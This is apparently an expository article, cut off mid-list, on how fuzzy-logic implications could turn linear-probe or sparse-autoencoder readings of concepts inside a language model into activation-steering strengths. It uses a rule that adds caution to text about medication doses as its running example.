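# Fuzzy implication for graded concept activations: from probe readings to steering strength

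## What is a rule over concept activations, and which meanings can "if" have?

A rule over concept activations is a conditional statement about what happens inside a neural network, such as "if the text concerns medication doses, express caution". The network here is a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes many thousands of intermediate numbers as it does so. Researchers can estimate from these numbers how strongly a concept such as medication dosing is present, and can alter them to make the text more cautious. The rule links the estimate to the alteration.

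In classical logic, "if A then C" has one meaning. It is false when A is true and C is false, and true in the other three cases. But estimates of concept activations inside a network are rarely wholly true or wholly false. Medication dosing may come out at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and caution at 0.1, which the classical truth table doesn't cover. Fuzzy logic, the branch of logic in which statements can be partly true, has several definitions of "if" that do. The five that matter most here are the Gödel, Goguen, Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes implications. All five match classical logic when both halves are wholly true or wholly false, but they can differ a great deal in between. Anyone who writes a rule over concept activations therefore chooses one of these definitions, possibly without realizing it.

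### Reading a concept from the activations

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar computational blocks. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) explain in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* that each block produces one vector per token, typically several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the activations. A token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. Early blocks tend to hold low-level features of the text and middle to late blocks more abstract ones, so a concept like medication dosing is more likely to appear after the early blocks. Researchers call the representation that passes from block to block the residual stream.

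Much of the work on reading activations rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If that holds, measuring the concept comes down to checking how far the current activation vector h points in the right direction. A linear probe does this. In the form that appears in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a probe computes

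a = σ(w·h + b)

where w is the direction, b is an offset, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes a reading of 0.5, and a raw score of about 1.39 becomes 0.8. To find w and b for medication dosing, one collects texts that concern doses and texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and fits a classifier to the resulting activations. The model itself stays frozen. The negative examples deserve some care. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* uses "hard negatives", which stay close in meaning to the positive examples but leave the concept out. For the dosing probe these might be pharmacy opening hours, or recipes with quantities in grams. Without them the probe could end up detecting numbers with units.

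A text has an activation vector for each token, so one also has to choose how to get a single reading from them. Common options are to use the last token's vector, average over all tokens, or take the maximum along each dimension. The choice affects how well the reading tracks the amount of a concept in the text. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on a given topic (environmental, social or governance matters in company reports), and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. With averaging, the rank correlation between score and number of sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93 across four models and three topics. For Gemma-4-31B-it on environmental text, it was 0.93 with averaging and 0.80 with the last token.

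That is decent evidence that probe scores carry graded information. It is weaker evidence about what any particular value means, since the probes were trained on yes-or-no labels and Hazenoot and colleagues leave validation against human-graded labels to future work. A reading of 0.8 could be the degree to which the text concerns doses or the degree of confidence that it does, and the two have different consequences for a rule. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) also uses linear probes to show concepts strengthening and weakening as the context grows, so a rule over activations gets a new value of *a* as the text continues.

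The usual objection to probes is that they show what information the activations contain, not how the model uses it. A probe can score well by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, and even a probe that has found the concept does not prove that the model relies on it. Interventions give stronger evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers changed an activation pattern that stood for a black tile on square e4 into one that stood for a white tile, and the network's moves changed to match.

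This objection seems less damaging for the "if" part of a rule than for the "then" part. Whether a text concerns medication doses is a fact about the text, so a probe that detects it reliably is good enough even if the model doesn't use that information. The "then" part involves steering, which works only if the model responds to the direction.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to get readings. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a list of candidate concepts without them. It is a small network that encodes an activation vector h as a much longer list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h approximately as b + Dz. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and a direction together with its coefficient is called a feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active coefficients.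 According to Chalmers, the largest autoencoder in a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and they treat any feature's description as a hypothesis to be tested on unseen examples and near misses. They also make two points that matter for rules. A feature's coefficient has no natural upper limit, and its scale depends on how the autoencoder normalises D, so it needs rescaling before it can be used as a number from 0 to 1. An inactive feature also does not show that the concept is absent, because the autoencoder may have split the concept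 over several features or absorbed it into a more specialised one. If a feature labelled "medication doses" stays at zero for a text about paediatric ibuprofen because a separate ibuprofen feature fired, the rule has nothing to act on, whichever meaning of "if" it uses.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the basic operation as

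h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction associated with the wanted behaviour, and α is the steering strength, which sets the size of the shift. The later blocks process the shifted vector and produce different probabilities for the next token. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that an intervention that continues at each new position can influence the whole response.

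A common way to compute v is as a difference of means. For caution, one runs the model on a batch of cautious answers and a batch of blunt ones, averages each batch's activations at a chosen block, and subtracts the blunt average from the cautious one. The steering vector need not be the same direction that a probe or an autoencoder uses for reading. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling the language in which a model answers, where difference-of-means vectors from the residual stream scored 84.5 and vectors built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, so the gap does not show which representation is better, but it is a reason to test candidates for v before choosing one.

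Once v is fixed, the remaining choice is the steering strength α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the intended behaviour does not emerge if α is too small, and that the model's general performance breaks down if it is too large. Many applications set α by hand and keep it constant. A rule over activations would instead set it from the probe reading, steering strongly when the text is plainly about doses and little or not at all when it is about gardening. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect of steering can differ substantially between concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers. Choosing a different definition of "if" will not fix a caution vector that works badly on medical prompts.

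### The running example, and rules that already exist

In the rule "if the text concerns medication doses, express caution", the "if" part is the antecedent and the "then" part is the consequent. The probe reading a measures how strongly the activations indicate medication dosing. The behaviour reading c measures how strongly caution is already present, and could come from a second probe or from a classifier that scores the output. Both readings range from 0 to 1.

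Logic deals in statements, and a concept on its own is neither true nor false, so a and c each need to be attached to a statement. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The dosing probe has the same limitation, since a leaflet that declines to give any dosing advice may well produce a high reading. So a should be attached to the broad statement "the text concerns medication doses". A narrower statement, such as "the text recommends a dose", would need a different probe and different training examples.

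*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of rules over activations. It trains a detector for a vocabulary of "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or asking someone to click a link, and lets users combine these into rules. One example rule refuses a request when the model is creating content and that content tells the reader to click something, grant access or hand over personal information. When a rule's condition holds, the system can stop the model, substitute a scripted reply or steer the activations, though the experiments evaluated only detection. Such rules are appealing because a person can read a rule, change it without retraining anything, and see afterwards which elements triggered it.

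GAVEL's detector gives each element a value between 0 and 1, but its rules are Boolean. Rozenfeld and colleagues reduce each element to present or absent over a stretch of conversation, then combine the results with classical "and", "or" and "not". They also describe soft scores, which they use to adjust the overall sensitivity. Boolean rules may be enough for deciding whether to refuse, since a refusal has no natural halfway point. But steering strength can take intermediate values, and a rule that treats 0.55 and 0.95 alike discards the information most relevant to setting α.

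A second difference is what "if" means. In GAVEL, "if" is a trigger, so the action follows whenever the condition comes true. In logic, an implication is a statement about a situation, and its truth depends on both the condition and the consequence. Suppose a paragraph on paracetamol doses already tells the reader to check with a pharmacist. A trigger would still fire, but an implication would already be satisfied, or nearly so, because c is high, which leaves little reason to steer further. Fuzzy implications extend this logical meaning of "if" to partial values.

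### Truth degrees and ways of saying "and"

In fuzzy logic, every statement has a truth degree, a number from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). The idea grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fuzzy Logic*). Its standard examples are vague words such as "tall". Peñaloza Nyssen's lecture notes *Fuzzy Logic* (2011) suggest that someone who measures 1.90 metres might be tall to degree 1, and someone who measures 1.85 metres to degree 0.8. The lower degree means that "tall" fits the second person a little less well, not that their height is in doubt.

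Fuzzy logic's main assumption is truth-functionality, which means that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Probabilities don't work this way. If rain and wind each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how they are correlated. Fuzzy logic gives a single answer, determined by the two degrees and the function used for "and".

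That function is a t-norm (short for triangular norm). A t-norm takes two degrees and returns one. Order and grouping make no difference to the result, raising either input never lowers it, and combining any degree x with 1 returns x. Three t-norms do most of the work:

- the minimum, min(x, y), which is also called the Gödel t-norm
- the product, xy
- the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, x + y − 1)

Suppose a text concerns medication doses to degree 0.8 and addresses a patient directly to degree 0.6. It does both to degree 0.6 under the minimum, 0.48 under the product and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz. Combining the 0.8 with itself leaves it at 0.8 under the minimum, but gives 0.64 under the product and 0.6 under Łukasiewicz, so under these last two, each use of a partly true premise weakens the argument. Another reason to focus on these three functions is that every other continuous t-norm is built from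 them, with different ones applying over different parts of the range.

### Two ways to build an implication

A fuzzy implication I(a, c) gives the truth degree of "if A then C" when A has degree a and C has degree c. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fuzzy Implication Functions* (Fernandez-Peralta, 2025) defines it as a function that never rises as a rises, never falls as c rises, and agrees with classical logic when both inputs are 0 or 1. For the dosing rule, this means that more dosing content with the same amount of caution cannot make the rule more true, and more caution cannot make it less true.

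*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies how fuzzy operators behave when a network learns from rules, and much later machine-learning work builds on it. Implications decrease in the first argument and increase in the second, but the paper's background section reverses these directions. The formal definition in its appendix is correct. The corner values also show the direction for the first argument, a, since I(0, 0) = 1 and I(1, 0) = 0 mean that I must fall as a goes from 0 to 1.

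Many functions meet these conditions. The largest equals 0 at a = 1, c = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The smallest equals 1 when a = 0 or c = 1 and 0 everywhere else. Fernandez-Peralta lists eleven basic implications, including these two, and then dozens of families. The five that matter here come from two constructions, each starting from a t-norm and a fact about classical "if".

R-implications start from modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then C" to "C". Let A have degree a and let the conditional have degree z. Combining the two with a t-norm T gives T(a, z), and the inference is safe as long as this does not exceed c, the degree that C actually has. The R-implication is the largest z that keeps the inference safe:

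I(a, c) = max{z : T(a, z) ≤ c}

Logicians call this function the residuum of T, and the "R" stands for residuation. For a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the largest z that keeps T(a, z) at or below c is 0.1 under the minimum, 0.125 under the product (from 0.8z ≤ 0.1), and 0.3 under Łukasiewicz (from 0.8 + z − 1 ≤ 0.1). Every R-implication is fully true when a ≤ c, because T(a, 1) = a and z can therefore be as large as 1.

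S-implications start from the classical equivalence between "if A then C" and "not A, or C". "Not" becomes 1 − a. "Or" comes from the t-norm through De Morgan's law, by which "x or y" is the negation of "not x and not y":

S(x, y) = 1 − T(1 − x, 1 − y)

For the three t-norms, this gives max(x, y), x + y − xy, and min(1, x + y). Substituting 1 − a for x and c for y gives the implication. For the product t-norm, the implication is (1 − a) + c − (1 − a)c, which simplifies to 1 − a + ac.

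| T-norm | R-implication | S-implication |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Gödel: 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | Kleene-Dienes: max(1 − a, c) |
| Product | Goguen: 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | Reichenbach: 1 − a + ac |
| Łukasiewicz | Łukasiewicz: min(1, 1 − a + c) | Łukasiewicz: min(1, 1 − a + c) |

In classical logic the two constructions give the same "if". Among these three t-norms, they agree only for Łukasiewicz, so one implication fills both cells of its row.

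The table also shows that the phrase "product implication" is ambiguous. Goguen and Reichenbach both come from the product t-norm. Peñaloza Nyssen uses "product implication" for Goguen, while van Krieken and colleagues put the label "product" on Goguen in one table and on Reichenbach in another. "Gödel" is ambiguous to a lesser degree, since van Krieken and colleagues also list Kleene-Dienes as the Gödel S-implication. A specification that gives only the term "product implication" does not identify a formula, but the names Goguen and Reichenbach do. The product residuum is named after Joseph Goguen because he presented it together with the product in a 1968–69 paper on the logic of inexact concepts (Hajek, 2005).

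### The five formulas on the same readings

Two situations show how much the formulas can differ. In one, the text is strongly about doses and shows almost no caution (a = 0.8, c = 0.1). In the other, it is moderately about doses and shows nearly as much caution (a = 0.6, c = 0.5).

| Implication | a = 0.8, c = 0.1 | a = 0.6, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Goguen | 0.125 | 0.83 |
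| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Reichenbach | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.20 | 0.50 |

All five implications give the first text a value between 0.1 and 0.3, a fairly clear breach of the rule. Their values differ more for the second text, which comes close to meeting the rule. If an operator wants the rule to be at least 0.75 true, the second text passes under Goguen or Łukasiewicz. It fails under the other three, so the system has to add caution, even though the probe, the model and the wording of the rule are the same.

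The formulas compare the two readings in different ways. Łukasiewicz uses the difference, so the rule's truth value is 0.1 below 1 because the caution reading is 0.1 below the dose reading. Goguen uses the ratio of caution to dose, 0.5/0.6, which is five-sixths. Under Gödel, once a exceeds c, the rule is exactly as true as the caution reading, whether a is 0.6 or 0.95. Reichenbach can be rewritten as 1 − a(1 − c), which is one minus the product of "about doses" and "not cautious". Kleene-Dienes takes the larger of "not about doses" (0.4) and "cautious" (0.5).

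The contrast between gap and ratio is sharpest for weak readings. A text that barely touches on doses might have a = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The gap is 0.1, the same as before, so Łukasiewicz again gives 0.9. Goguen drops to 0.5 and Gödel to 0.1, while Reichenbach gives 0.82 and Kleene-Dienes 0.8. Treating a passing mention of aspirin as a serious breach would be odd, so the Gödel result looks hard to defend here. But that judgement depends on how reliable low probe readings are, and a Gödel rule is easy to explain to someone who has to check it.

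The formulas also differ when the two readings are equal. With a = c = 0.5, the rule is fully true under the three R-implications (Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz), but its truth value is 0.75 under Reichenbach and 0.5 under Kleene-Dienes. Under the last two, the rule is fully true only if the text has no dosing content or is fully cautious.

Łukasiewicz never gives a lower value than any of the other four implications, Goguen never gives a lower value than Gödel, and Reichenbach never gives a lower value than Kleene-Dienes. Goguen and Reichenbach, the two "product" implications, have no fixed order. Reichenbach is higher in the first column of the table and Goguen is higher in the second, so swapping one for the other does not make a rule uniformly stricter or more lenient.

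The five formulas agree on three edges of the unit square. They all return 1 when a = 0 or c = 1, and they all return c when a = 1. They differ on the fourth edge, c = 0, where "if A then C" amounts to "not A". Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes return 1 − a there, so a faint reading of a = 0.01 leaves the rule 0.99 true. Gödel and Goguen return 0 for every a above 0, so the same faint reading makes the rule wholly false when caution is wholly absent.

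## Is a probe reading a degree of truth or a degree of confidence?

The five implications take truth degrees as inputs, so a rule that receives a probe reading of 0.6 treats "the text concerns medication doses" as true to degree 0.6. But the number could have at least three meanings:

- The text concerns doses to degree 0.6. For example, a leaflet on childhood fever spends a little over half its length on how much ibuprofen to give, and the rest on fluids and sleep.
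- There is a 60% chance that the text concerns doses. Someone writes "two at night and one in the morning", which could refer to tablets or to scoops of dog food.
- A raw magnitude comes out at 0.6 after rescaling. An autoencoder feature for dosing has an activation of 12, and the largest activation in some reference collection was 20.

Moderate caution suits the leaflet but not the ambiguous message, where it is too weak if "two" refers to tablets and unnecessary if it refers to dog food. It might be better to ask the user which is meant, since the answer would resolve the ambiguity. Asking wouldn't help with the leaflet, because its content really is mixed.

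If the system has to answer the ambiguous message without asking, the right steering strength depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose leaving out a needed warning is four times as bad as adding a needless one, and the harm from each grows in proportion to the error. Full steering is then best at any probability above 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad and their harm grows with the square of the error, the best strength is 0.6 of the full amount. So steering in proportion to confidence can be right, but only under particular assumptions about the harm from errors.

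We can't choose a sensible response to the rescaled magnitude until we know what an activation of 12 means. If ordinary pharmacy leaflets also score about 12, the text is as much about doses as texts usually get. Adding one text with an activation of 40 to the reference collection would lower the reading to 0.3, even though the original text hasn't changed.

*Possibilistic logic*, by Dubois, Lang and Prade, uses the sentence "John is tall" to distinguish truth from uncertainty. If we know John's height, the sentence has a degree of truth. If we know only that John is tall, the same degrees rank his possible heights and express our uncertainty about his actual height, which is definite.

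### Gradual, certainty and possibility rules

Fuzzy rules also have several meanings. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *What are fuzzy rules and how to use them*, surveyed them and argued that their diversity had caused many misunderstandings in fuzzy control. Ughetto, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, gave the formulas and showed what each kind of rule does when its condition holds only partly.

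Possibility theory gives each candidate outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (nothing rules it out). In the running example, the candidates are answers with different amounts of caution. I(a, c) is then the degree to which the rule allows an answer with caution c when the text concerns doses to degree a.

A gradual rule has the form "the more A, the more C", as in "the redder the tomato, the riper it is". Its formula is an R-implication, which is the Gödel implication when the t-norm is the minimum. If the condition holds to degree a = 0.6, a Gödel rule fully allows every answer whose caution c is at least 0.6, and allows a less cautious answer only to degree c. As a falls, the rule fully allows a wider range of answers.

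A certainty rule has the form "the more A, the more certainly C", as in "the younger a man, the more certainly he is single". Ughetto and colleagues model it with Kleene-Dienes, max(1 − a, c), and note that the product version, Reichenbach, behaves similarly. At a = 0.6, every answer is possible to at least degree 0.4, even one with no caution, and only a fully cautious answer is possible to degree 1. A weaker condition raises that minimum but leaves full caution as the target.

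A possibility rule has the form "the more A, the more possible C", as in "the more cloudy the sky, the more possible it will rain soon". Its formula is the conjunction min(a, c), which gives a lower limit on possibility, whereas the implications give an upper limit. Mamdani and Assilian introduced rules of this form in 1975, and the rules became common in fuzzy control. They specify which combinations are feasible without excluding any others, so a value of 0 means only that the rule does not guarantee that a combination is possible.

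The table gives the values at a = 0.6 for answers with increasing caution.

| Rule | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (gradual) | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Goguen (gradual) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz (mixed) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Reichenbach (certainty) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes (certainty) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Minimum (possibility) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

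Like a certainty rule, the Łukasiewicz implication sets a minimum membership degree for the output, and like a gradual rule, it widens the range of output values with full membership. Ughetto and colleagues single it out for this combination, which is consistent with its being both an R-implication and an S-implication.

Their worked example is a system for pricing one-room flats. An expert's certainty rule links a distance of about 15 to 20 minutes from the university to a price of about $35,000 to $60,000, and excludes prices above $65,000. A possibility rule summarising four recent sales links that distance and a size of about 30 to 32 square metres to a price of about $43,000 to $50,000. A 31-square-metre flat 18 minutes from the university fully meets the conditions of both rules. Its owner can count on a price between $43,000 and $50,000, might get $55,000 to $60,000, and cannot expect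 more than $65,000.

If the flat is 22 minutes away instead, its degree for distance is one third, because the degree falls in a straight line from 1 at 20 minutes to 0 at 23. Both rules become less informative. The certainty rule now leaves every price possible to degree two thirds or more, so it excludes less, and the possibility rule guarantees its price range only to degree one third.

Ughetto and colleagues suggest identifying the kind of rule by how a partly met condition should affect the conclusion. In "if the speed is much too high, brake strongly", a smaller excess calls for gentler braking, so the rule is gradual. In "if a vegetable is big and orange, it is a pumpkin", a vegetable that isn't really big may still be fully a pumpkin, but with less certainty.

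The dosing rule is a gradual rule if the operator wants caution to grow with the amount of dosing content, and a certainty rule if the operator thinks dosing texts normally need full caution, with exceptions such as pharmacology exam questions. A possibility rule would mean only that caution is an acceptable response to dosing texts, so it would give no reason to steer a blunt answer toward caution.

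A certainty rule, like a gradual rule, can take a degree of truth as its input. In "the younger a man, the more certainly he is single", the input is how young the man is, which is a degree of truth, and the uncertainty concerns the conclusion. The same formula also describes a strict rule whose input is uncertain. Dubois and colleagues represent "it is at least α-certain that x is A" as max(A(x), 1 − α), where A(x) is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. If a strict rule leads from A to C, the same certainty α carries over to C, which gives the Kleene-Dienes form with α in place of a. But this α is a degree of necessity (one minus the possibility of the opposite), and a probe doesn't output that either.

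### What a logistic probe outputs

A logistic probe learns from yes-or-no labels. Its training penalty is lowest when the output for a given activation vector equals the share of positive labels among texts with that vector. The output therefore estimates a class probability, the second of the three meanings at the start of this section. Nothing in the procedure pushes the fever leaflet's reading towards 0.6. If the labellers marked every text that mentions a dose as positive, a good probe would give the leaflet a reading near 1.

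The scale is also easy to change without changing the order of the readings. For example, doubling w and b in the probe formula moves a reading of 0.8 to 0.94. With c = 0.85, a Gödel rule is fully true at the original reading but true only to degree 0.85 at the new one. The steepness of the probe's curve depends partly on regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small in training.

Whether a probe's outputs work as probabilities can be tested. A probe is well calibrated if its readings match the share of texts that are positive, so that about 60% of the texts with readings near 0.6 are positive. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the texts into bins by reading, finds the gap between the average reading and the share of positives in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. Researchers generally regard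 an ECE below 0.05 as good.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether medical answers were correct, using four models and four writing styles. On textbook-style questions, the probes ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 78% of the time. But the mean expected calibration error (ECE) over the 16 combinations of model and style was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the raw scores on separate data, reduced it to 0.135, but the error stayed above 0.05 in all but one combination. For one model, the best cutoff between correct and incorrect ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. For that model, a rule that treated a reading of 0.6 the same way in textbook prose and clinical notes would be unreliable.

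In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) got much better calibration from the probe that sets steering strength in their method, DSAS. They reduced the activations to five dimensions and trained on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They tested the probes on 600 held-out, human-labelled comments from the same dataset, half of them toxic. Across three models, the ECE was between 0.025 and 0.049. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one fitted number, changed it by only about 0.01.

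This is good evidence for calibration on similar comments, but the test used the average activation of each comment, whereas DSAS applies the probe to single tokens. The test also pooled predictions across layers, so overconfidence in one layer could cancel underconfidence in another. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that their method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, since the probe only has to put tokens in the right order and a global setting controls the overall strength. An implication needs more than the right order because it compares a with c, so the dosing scale and the caution scale have to match in some meaningful way.

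Suppose the dosing probe is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the texts concern doses, but only 5% of the texts in actual use do. If dosing texts and other texts otherwise look the same as before, a reading of 0.6 then corresponds to a probability of about 7%. This correction makes sense only for confidence, because the degree to which a text concerns doses doesn't depend on how common such texts are.

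Several other results suggest that calibration depends on the task and the training. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear models had the lowest calibration error, and replacing them with small neural networks increased it in every domain. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained probes on the Brier loss, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, to estimate whether a model's verdicts were right. The probes beat all the alternatives on tasks with objective answers, but for one model family they only roughly matched majority voting on preference tasks.

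Even good calibration doesn't establish whose confidence a probe reading represents. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates its probes before treating their outputs as probabilities, and cautions that the results need not equal the model's own credence (its subjective probability). This is probably harmless for the dosing rule, because the operator needs to know how often such texts concern doses, whatever the model's credence.

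### Do readings follow intensity?

Calibration shows that a probe reading works as a degree of confidence, but it is little evidence that the reading works as a degree of truth. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) blurs this distinction by taking its probes' low calibration error (an ECE of 0.010 or less) as support for using them to detect finer degrees of AI editing. A probe could be perfectly calibrated on wholly human and wholly machine-written texts and still give erratic readings on lightly edited ones. Testing for this would require texts with known amounts of editing, much as Hazenoot and colleagues used paragraphs with known numbers of on-topic sentences.

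Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) has perhaps the closest result to the running example. The researchers derived directions for emotion concepts from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. They then gave the model prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

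That signal is graded, even though it was obtained without graded labels. However, it tracks the danger of the dose rather than the topic, since a message about a safe dose is as much about medication doses as a message about a fatal one. It might be a better antecedent than a topic probe for a rule such as "the more dangerous the dose, the more caution".

Other work gives a more mixed picture of how models represent order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that ordered concepts in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters lie along roughly straight lines in rank order, most cleanly for sizes, less so for digits and least for months. Each concept had its own subspace, with no general direction for "more". Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, table position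 and numeric magnitude in three models. They found one-dimensional curves where the token itself determines the value, and higher-dimensional or incoherent patterns where the model has to combine information across positions or extract meaning. How much a text concerns doses seems to belong to the second group.

Intensity words are also an unreliable way to test a scale. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how strongly models activate a concept when told to think about it, and found that intensifying words had inconsistent effects across models, with reversed effects in some. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model turned ten intensity words into numerical actions but produced only five distinct typical values, with "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all at 0.50. That experiment measured outputs, not activations, but it is a reason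 to be careful with test texts that say "slightly about doses".

### Putting autoencoder features on a scale from 0 to 1

Sparse-autoencoder features raise a different problem because their raw values have no upper limit and are neither probabilities nor truth degrees. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a feature's activation is the encoder's output, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that a standard activation grows with the length of the input vector as well as with its alignment to the feature. A token with an unusually long activation vector can therefore score highly without containing more of the concept. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records only whether a feature is present, on the grounds that the magnitude is too poorly understood to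 use by default.

The ambiguity remains after rescaling because different methods give different values. For the earlier feature with an activation of 12, dividing by the largest observed value, 20, gives 0.6. If the average positive activation is 8, dividing by that gives 1.5, which one would have to cap at 1. If 12 is higher than 95% of the activations in the reference collection, a percentile scale gives 0.95. Fitting a logistic curve to labelled texts gives another value, which is again a class probability. At c = 0.7, the three R-implications are fully true for 0.6 but not for 0.95 or 1.

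*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) measured the effect of such a choice in a model of disease histories. The study matched each autoencoder feature with a readable rule for when it is active and scored the match. Dividing each feature's activations by their average positive value left the ranking of scores almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.985) but changed 9.5% of the scores by more than 0.10. For a system with only a few features and rules, these individual changes matter more than the correlation.

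Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, offers a more careful approach for single neurons, which could carry over to features. Wilam subtracts a neuron's average activation on ordinary input and divides by its spread, so that a value of 2 means two ordinary spreads above average. Wilam measures both at similar positions in the text, because a neuron's ordinary behaviour varies with position, and draws a second set of prompts from the same declared population to see how much the result changes. This gives a comparable unit with a known amount of noise. The unit still isn't a truth degree, because someone has to decide which value counts as "fully about doses", but they can write that decision down and check it against human ratings.

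How much the scale matters depends on the formula. Ughetto and colleagues note that the minimum, the maximum and order reversal need only an ordering of the degrees, while the product needs a ratio scale, on which 0.6 means twice as much as 0.3. The Goguen and Reichenbach formulas both use the product, and the Łukasiewicz formula uses differences. The Gödel formula requires the least of the five, but it still needs a and c to share one ordering.

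### Should probability replace fuzzy logic here?

If a reading expresses confidence, one could object that it belongs in probability theory and that fuzzy connectives will mishandle it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a text concerns doses. The chance that it both does and doesn't is zero, but a fuzzy "and" gives 0.5 using the minimum and 0.25 using the product. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* accepts that degrees of belief are not truth-functional, as the earlier rain and wind example showed. It argues that a system that treats them as truth-functional either reduces to ordinary true-or-false logic or is very limited.

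The paper replies that this objection doesn't apply to degrees of truth, which are usually truth-functional. Someone who has read every word of the fever leaflet is certain about its contents, but the leaflet is still only partly about doses. I think this reply succeeds, but it defends fuzzy logic only where the probe reading is a degree of truth. The objection still applies to an ordinary logistic probe on a yes-or-no condition.

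The two kinds of number can work together, though. Let p be the probability that the text concerns doses, treated as a yes-or-no matter, and let c be the degree of caution in the answer. If the text concerns doses, all five implications give the rule a truth degree of c. If it doesn't, they all give 1. The expected truth degree is therefore

p·c + (1 − p)·1 = 1 − p + pc

which is the Reichenbach formula, whichever of the five implications one started with. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, it comes to 0.7. The average does hide something, since the rule is fully true in 40% of such cases and only half true in the rest. An operator who needs a minimum level of caution whenever a text does concern doses should look at c alone.

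If caution is also a yes-or-no matter, with probability c, the rule becomes the statement "no doses, or caution". Its probability depends on how often doses and caution occur together. Kleene-Dienes gives the lowest possible value, Łukasiewicz gives the highest, and Reichenbach gives the value if the two are independent. Gödel and Goguen can fall outside this range. For a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, they give 0.1 and 0.125, while the lowest possible probability is 0.2. Goguen instead gives the highest possible probability of caution given that the text concerns doses.

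A reading can also reflect uncertainty about a degree. Suppose a text is equally likely to concern doses to degree 0.2 or to degree 1, so the average is 0.6, and c = 0.5. Under the Gödel implication, the rule's expected truth degree is 0.75, but putting the average reading into the formula gives 0.5, which is too low. Under Łukasiewicz, the expected truth degree is also 0.75, but the average reading gives 0.9, which is too high. Reichenbach gives 0.7 both ways because it is the only one of the five that is linear in a.

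## How can an implication be turned into a steering strength?

An implication gives the truth degree of a rule, and that alone doesn't settle how hard to steer. At a dose reading of 0.8 and a caution reading of 0.1, the dosing rule is true to degree 0.3 under Łukasiewicz. The answer clearly breaks the rule, but 0.3 isn't a value for α, the steering strength. There are at least three ways to get one:

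- Steer to the required level. Find the smallest caution reading that would make the rule true enough, and push until the answer reaches it.
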